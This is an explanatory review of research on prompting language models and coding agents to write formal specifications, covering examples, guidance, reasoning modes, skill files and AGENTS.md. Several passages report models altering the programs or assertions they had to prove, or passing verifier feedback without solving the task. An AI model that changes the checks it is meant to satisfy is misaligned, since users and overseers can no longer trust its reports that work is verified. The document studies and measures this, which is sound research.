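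This is the best evidence so far that examples can help even a strong reasoning model a great deal. Given a description of the format, GPT-5 still got the syntax wrong in almost half of the tests. However, the prompts with examples also explained more of the language, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the examples. The examples also reduced the amount of reasoning GPT-5 wrote before it answered, which made the longest prompt the cheapest to run.

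In the three runs with five examples, all 11 remaining syntax errors came from writing empty relations incorrectly. The tests give the contents of each relation as an equation, and both sides must be relations of the same kind. If nobody has borrowed anything, the equation has to be `borrowed = none->none`, but GPT-5 wrote the equivalent of `borrowed = none`. Alloy also accepts `no borrowed`, but GPT-5 had struggled with that form too in an earlier attempt. The prompt included a test that showed how to write an empty relation, so one example wasn't always enough for such an odd rule. A short script could correct these errors.

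Examples helped less with the meaning of the tests. Nine of the 14 tests that contradicted the official answer concerned the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, but in the official solution it means professors who teach a course together. No example from another domain would show which meaning was intended. Many students had made the same mistake.

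### Guidance and missing test results in TLA+

TLA+ describes how a whole system behaves over time. Amazon has used it to check its cloud services, where many machines act at once and some errors appear only with unlucky timing. A specification gives the possible starting states and a rule for moving from one state to the next. Here is one for a lamp with a switch (an illustration):

```tla
---- MODULE Lamp ----
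VARIABLE on
Init == on = FALSE
Next == on' = ~on
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_on
TypeOK == on \in {TRUE, FALSE}
====
```

The lamp is initially off. `on'` is the value of `on` after a step and `~` means "not", so each `Next` step toggles the lamp. `Spec` combines the initial state with `Next`. `TypeOK` is a property that should hold in every state.

Two programs check such a file. SANY, a parser, tests only whether the file is well formed. TLC, a model checker, visits every reachable state of a finite version of the system and checks the properties listed in a configuration file. A specification can pass TLC without matching what somebody wanted. If the rule were `on' = on`, the lamp would never come on, but `TypeOK` would still hold and TLC would report no error.

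Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, asked 25 open models to write TLA+ from English comments for 26 existing specifications, for a total of 650 runs per prompt. The few-shot prompt had three examples, each pairing comments with a complete specification. The "progressive" prompt also had three examples, plus messages about the module declaration, variables, operators and temporal properties, in that order. Comparing these two prompts is similar to comparing the few-shot and least-to-most prompts in Java. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model answered once, after reading all the messages, or built the file in several steps.

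| Prompt | Passed SANY | Passed TLC |
|---|---|---|
| Three examples | 173 (26.6%) | 0 |
| Three examples and guidance | 162 (24.9%) | 56 (8.6%) |

The researchers conclude that only progressive prompting produces semantically correct specifications. The gap of 56 to 0 is statistically very large, but the zero is almost certainly an artefact.

In a note on their main results, they attribute the zeros to modules that TLC couldn't find and to conflicts over the directories where it stores its states. In their analysis of TLC failures, they attribute 97.2% of the few-shot failures to the test environment. That figure is misleading because it counts all 650 runs except 18 with configuration errors, and so includes the 477 files that had failed to parse. They give a specific cause for only 177 failures, of which 159 (about 90%) were missing modules and 18 were configuration errors.

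With the guided prompt, TLC failed to find a module only 12 times. Both prompts covered the same 26 systems and contained three examples, so it is hard to see why the wording would make such a difference. SANY also has to load the modules that a file imports. If it found them and TLC didn't, the researchers had probably set up the two programs differently.

The results for individual models are just as odd. With examples alone, Qwen3-30B wrote 23 files that parsed, but none passed TLC. With guidance, it wrote only 11 that parsed, but 10 of those passed. Bisharat and colleagues also tried two prompts that supplied half or more of the human-written specification and asked for the rest. These prompts produced 172 files that parsed, but none passed TLC.

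The paper's tests of commercial models contradict its conclusion too. With three examples and no guidance, GPT-5 wrote 26 files that parsed, and 7 passed TLC. Across all five commercial models, 15 of 130 runs (11.5%) passed, compared with 8.6% for open models with guidance. This shows that a few-shot prompt can produce specifications that pass, but not that guidance is useless, because the commercial models are stronger.

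The missing results could change which prompt did better. With guidance, 35% of the open models' parsed files passed TLC. If the 173 files from the few-shot prompt had passed at the same rate, about 60 would have passed, slightly more than with guidance. At the commercial models' rate of 13%, about 23 would have passed, and guidance would have kept a clear lead. Rerunning TLC on those 173 files with the modules in place would show which prompt produced more passing files, and would require no new model calls.

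Only the parsing result remains, since it doesn't depend on TLC. On average, guidance made no detectable difference, because a difference of 11 files out of 650 is less than one standard error. But some individual models changed a lot, in both directions. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 17 parsed files to 6 and Qwen3-30B from 23 to 11, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 11 to 18 and Llama 3.2 1B from 2 to 12. Each model ran once per specification, so smaller changes could easily be noise.

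More than 243 of the guided files also lacked the line of equals signs that must end every module, an error that Bisharat and colleagues rarely saw with the other prompts. They blame the division of the work into steps, which can lead a model to write one part of a file and omit what must surround it. A script could add the missing line, and some of those files might then parse, so the guided prompt's 24.9% may understate how much it helped the models.

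## Models that reason without being prompted, and written procedures for coding agents

GPT-5, which wrote the Alloy tests, is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem before it answers, even without being prompted to. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. These models already plan and check their work, which is much of what procedural prompts instruct them to do. They still can't infer a team's private conventions, and they make mistakes with the rules of rarely used tools. Developers now often put these conventions and rules in files that coding agents read as they work.

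### How training took over the planning

Developers train these models by reinforcement learning. They choose problems whose answers software can check, such as sums with a known result or functions with unit tests, and the model writes several attempts at each, including its reasoning. In the simplest version, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training then changes the weights so that text like that in the better attempts becomes more probable. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, the size of the change depends on how an attempt compares with the others on the same problem:

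$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The score applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning, so nobody has to mark individual steps or describe a good procedure. If attempts that start with edge cases succeed more often, training makes the model start with them more often.

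This can replace the general parts of a procedure, such as "plan before you write" and probably "write the postconditions before the body". It can't teach a fact that never affected a reward. For example, a model can't deduce that a team wants every function that opens a file to use the team's own logging wrapper. The same is true of Alloy's odd rule about empty relations, which GPT-5 kept getting wrong despite its reasoning. Such rules have to come from training, the prompt or an error message.

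### Prompting a model that already reasons

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that worked examples with reasoning, taken from the test datasets, significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. Even with model-generated examples, the most advanced reasoning model scored lower than with none. An instruction to reason, without examples, raised scores only marginally. The paper suggests that examples distract the model, which has to adapt to their style and format as well as solve the problem.

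That result concerns examples of reasoning, whereas an example that pairs a problem with finished code doesn't impose a style of reasoning. GPT-5 gained 50 percentage points in Alloy from a prompt that showed the format.

A small gain from chain-of-thought prompting can also mean that the model was reasoning both with and without the prompt. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons the model could reason in writing even when it was supposed to answer directly. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. The researchers therefore also forced direct answers by starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words.

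With its reasoning mode off, the most accurate of their 36 models scored 2.7 points higher with chain-of-thought prompting than when it was simply asked for an answer, and 16.0 points higher than when it was forced to answer without written reasoning. A developer would gain only the 2.7 points by changing the prompt. The 16.0 points are closer to the full benefit of written reasoning, most of which this model got without the prompt. In arithmetic, changing the baseline reversed the apparent effect of adding five worked examples. Users can't turn reasoning off in the current flagship models, so the older comparisons are hard to repeat on them.

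### Thinking and non-thinking modes on C specifications

Some open models still let users turn reasoning on or off. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to measure how much reasoning helps models write specifications for Frama-C. Each of its 630 C programs contains an assertion, and the model has to add the contracts and loop invariants needed to prove it. The prompt contains only the task instructions and the code, so comparing the two modes measures the effect of trained reasoning, not of prompted steps.

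The models sometimes changed the program or the assertion they were supposed to prove. Xu and colleagues added a faithfulness check, which accepts an output only if the code keeps the original structure and every original assertion. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage solved in one attempt before and after that check. The older programs date from before 2025, and the newer ones come from a 2025 verification contest.

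| Model | Older, thinking off | Older, thinking on | Newer, thinking off | Newer, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.3 → 24.6 | 38.5 → 30.5 | 4.1 → 2.9 | 16.1 → 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.0 → 23.2 | 43.6 → 30.3 | 3.8 → 2.1 | 6.5 → 4.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 20.2 → 17.2 | 32.6 → 27.1 | 8.5 → 7.4 | 14.0 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.8 → 11.5 | 37.1 → 34.9 | 3.5 → 1.9 | 8.2 → 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.0 → 6.3 | 32.4 → 27.4 | 1.0 → 0.3 | 9.0 → 7.4 |
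| Average | 23.3 → 16.6 | 36.8 → 30.1 | 4.2 → 2.9 | 10.8 → 9.1 |

(For Qwen3-235B, the two modes are separately trained versions of the model.)

The check lowered every score but hardly changed the benefit of thinking, which stayed at 13.5 points on the older programs and fell from 6.6 points to 6.2 on the newer ones. The largest relative gain in the paper, 2,466%, is less dramatic than it sounds, since Qwen3-32B went from about 1 program in 360 to about 27 in 360 on the newer programs.

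Thinking also helped Qwen3-32B more than extra attempts did on the older programs. A single attempt with thinking used about 2,045 tokens and was faithful and verified on 27.4% of programs. Without thinking, an attempt used about 208 tokens, so 32 attempts would use about 6,650, and at least one of the 32 was faithful and verified on 25.2% of programs.

Some of the rejected edits were harmless. In one case, an assertion required every element of an array to be 0, and the model changed it to allow a 1 at positions above about 16 million. The array had fewer than 100,000 elements, so the two versions were equivalent for that program. Rejecting the output was still correct, because a verification tool shouldn't change the claim it has to prove.

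### A study that leaves the steps out on purpose

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, gave models no step-by-step guidance. They wanted to avoid redundant or overly prescriptive instructions, and to measure the models' own ability instead of their skill at following a hand-made strategy. Their one-shot prompt did include a worked example, a function that adds two numbers.

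Six models wrote specifications of the 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. To pass, a specification had to compile, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to prove that it accepted every correct input-output pair, an average of 756 per problem. The specification failed if Gemini could prove that it accepted any of ten wrong pairs.

| Model | Compiled | Passed |
|---|---|---|
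| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 2 |

These scores are very low, but only 50 of the 164 specifications written by human experts passed the same test. Gemini often couldn't finish the proofs even when the specification was probably fine, so the pass counts understate the quality of the specifications. They also can't show whether leaving the steps out did any harm, because no condition included them.

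Among the three best models, 70 of the 156 compilation failures involved mixing up types, such as Rocq's `nat` (natural numbers) and `Z` (integers), and another 34 lacked an import. The prompt told the models to include import statements, but its worked example had none and used a type called `int` instead of `nat` or `Z`. A better example might have prevented some of these errors, but advice about the order of work probably wouldn't have.

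### A rule that reasoning didn't supply

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DatalogBench*, tested newer models on Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. Here is a program that works out which places one can reach through a network of roads (an illustration):

```prolog
.decl road(x: number, y: number)
.decl reachable(x: number, y: number)
reachable(x, y) :- road(x, y).
reachable(x, z) :- road(x, y), reachable(y, z).
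```

The last line means `z` is reachable from `x` if a road leads from `x` to some `y` and `z` is reachable from `y`. The researchers used a dialect called Soufflé, in which every relation needs a `.decl` line, including any helper relation the model adds.

The models had to turn 136 English questions into programs. Adding an input-output example, meaning some input facts with the output they should produce, raised the average share of correct programs by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 10.6) when the prompt gave only the relations' names and types, and by 5.7 points (2.3 to 9.1) when it also described the relations in words. But such an example clarifies the request, as the test cases of Khojah and colleagues do, so the result doesn't show what effect a proper few-shot prompt would have.

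One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ran with thinking on and off. The researchers also scored its programs after software had added any missing declarations, with no change to the rules (figures are percentages of tasks, without the input-output example or descriptions):

| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Compiled | Correct | Correct with declarations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 67.9 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
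| Thinking on | 60.0 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

Thinking added only 1.9 points when the programs were judged as written, but 13.7 points once the missing declarations were added. The model apparently wrote much better rules when it reasoned, but often didn't declare the helper relations they used. Trained reasoning leaves this kind of omission, and a short script can fix part of it without any change to the prompt.

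DatalogBench includes GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are newer than the models in the main Dafny, VeriFast and Java experiments. Claude Opus 5 did best of the three with a single call, solving 75.7% of the tasks. The separate effects of expert steps and worked examples appear to be untested on the stronger models released since.

### Following the expert's loop

A coding agent is a language model with tools, so it can edit a file, run a program on that file and use the output to decide what to do next. This lets it work in a loop with a verifier, as Misu and colleagues did when they wrote Dafny by hand.

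Li, Jiang and colleagues compared agents with single calls to the same models. Each agent had up to four turns, and after each turn it received either the compiler's error or a sample of the facts its program got wrong on one test input. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 53.2% with a single call to 83.1% in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 64.2% to 86.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. These gains are several times the gain from an input-output example. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts and the file and shell tools, since the study didn't separate their effects from the effect of the feedback.

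The feedback reduced compilation errors more than it reduced incorrect results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, compilation failures fell from an average of 35.0 per run to 0.3, while programs that compiled but didn't give the right results fell only from 28.7 to 22.7. An agent can also satisfy the feedback without solving the task. About one in eight programs that were correct on the test input failed on other inputs, much as a Dafny method can verify against a weak postcondition and still be wrong.

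LiveFMBench gives a rough idea of how a fixed procedure interacts with feedback. Xu and colleagues took apart AutoSpec, which splits a C program into places that need annotations, asks the model about them one at a time and filters the answers with the verifier. They ran it with only the splitting, with only the verifier feedback, and with both (percentages solved on the older programs, in one attempt):

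| Model | Direct prompt | Splitting only | Feedback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3 | 31.9 | 43.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 6.3 | 32.2 | 36.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 27.4 | 33.5 | 55.1 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7 | 14.2 | 66.0 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 30.3 | 30.1 | 75.5 | 60.7 |

Once the models had feedback, the imposed splitting helped the two that weren't thinking and hurt the three that were. This fits the idea that trained reasoning can replace general planning, and that an imposed plan may then interfere. On the newer programs, the splitting hurt all five models. But AutoSpec's plan is crude because it hides connections between parts of the program, and an expert's procedure might do better. AutoSpec also puts examples in its prompts, so the improvement over the direct prompt isn't due to splitting and feedback alone.

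SkillForge, a Dafny system by Liu and colleagues, turns the order of an expert's repairs into a procedure by matching repair prompts to the verifier's errors. For example, it uses a prompt for invariants when an invariant is missing, and a prompt for a small code repair when the error is in the body. SkillForge verified 11 more problems than the best rival system, which verified 85.4% of them.

One of SkillForge's rules looks risky. If the verifier can't prove a postcondition, SkillForge treats the specification as incomplete and tries to strengthen it. That is the right response when `FindSmallest` is missing its precondition. But if the function body is wrong, a stronger precondition could exclude the inputs on which it fails.

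### Skill files

Developers can now give an agent a written procedure as a *skill*, a folder the agent can open when a task calls for it, instead of pasting the procedure into every prompt. The main file, usually called `SKILL.md`, contains instructions, and the folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) sets out principles for a skill for the Rust verifier Verus. It recommends that the main file explain how to approach the task, which tools to use, which mistakes are common and how to handle errors. In terms of the two-by-two grid, a skill can combine procedure, facts, worked examples and finished code, so if a skill improves results, the improvement alone doesn't show which of these helped.

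*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills that experts had selected or written. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, possibly because models already know more about programming.

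The average gain is probably too high for tasks in general, because the researchers rejected tasks on which the conditions showed no measurable difference when they built the benchmark. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, the skills often contained ready-made scripts, exact file formats or quirks of a data source. Such information can help an agent complete a task it would otherwise fail, whatever order it works in. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of steps, examples and code.

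Adding a skill can make results worse when a model already knows the field well, as in web development. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) reports a test of 31 public skills on 1,000 web development tasks with four models. Adding a relevant skill lowered the average success rate by 1.3% to 4.2% and raised token costs by 72% to 394%. Among the skills that did help, rules about what to avoid worked better than content with many examples. The opposite happened in Alloy, where the models had a format to learn.

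An agent also has to find the right skill and open it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) compared three set-ups on 84 SkillsBench tasks: agents told to load the selected skills, agents that could choose whether to load them, and agents that had to pick them out from irrelevant ones. Performance dropped substantially from one set-up to the next.

### Repository instruction files

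A repository instruction file, often called `AGENTS.md`, sits in a software project's main folder, and the agent receives it at the start of each session. It typically describes the project's layout, tools and coding style. More than 60,000 public projects have one, and companies that make coding agents recommend writing one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested such files in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, using four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and increased costs by up to 19%. The agents followed the instructions, ran more tests and read more files, but descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

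Agents used the package manager `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't, so the files conveyed the team's conventions. But the tests checked only whether the code worked, so agents got little or no credit for using the team's preferred tools. The researchers had also used a model to rewrite the task descriptions in precise detail, which may have left less for the instruction files to add.

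### Procedures written by people and by models

It would be convenient if agents could write their own procedures. In SkillsBench, three agents first wrote skills for the tasks and then worked with only those skills. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with no skills:

| Agent and model | Skills selected or written by experts | Skills written by the agent |
|---|---|---|
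| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Part of the loss would have occurred even if the agents had written good skills, because they sometimes never opened them and because writing them took the place of work on the task. Agents also wrote some skills that were confidently wrong, since an agent that doesn't know a tool's rules can't write a correct guide to it.

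The pattern for repository files is similar but weaker. On the 138 tasks, files written by models lowered the success rate by 2 points, which wasn't significant (p = 0.37). Files written by developers did better than those written by models (p = 0.038). This is only modest evidence, because it is the one significant result among four comparisons and wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

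Models may write better procedures if they first learn from a verifier. *VeriSkill* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an existing skill for Dafny, Frama-C or VeriFast and has an agent use it on training problems. For each failure, the system judges whether the skill was at fault, since the problem may be unprovable or the solver too weak. It then groups similar failures and writes a general lesson that must state when it applies and when it doesn't. The system adds the lesson to the skill only if doing so raises the success rate on separate validation problems and the agent leaves the original program unchanged.

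Jia and colleagues report that the resulting skills beat the unrevised ones and those from other self-revision methods on all three verifiers. The validation step is a sensible safeguard but a weak one for Dafny. They split 200 Dafny tasks 4:1:5, which leaves only 20 for validation, so a lesson can qualify if the agent solves just one more problem with it. An agent's results can easily vary that much between two runs with the same skill.
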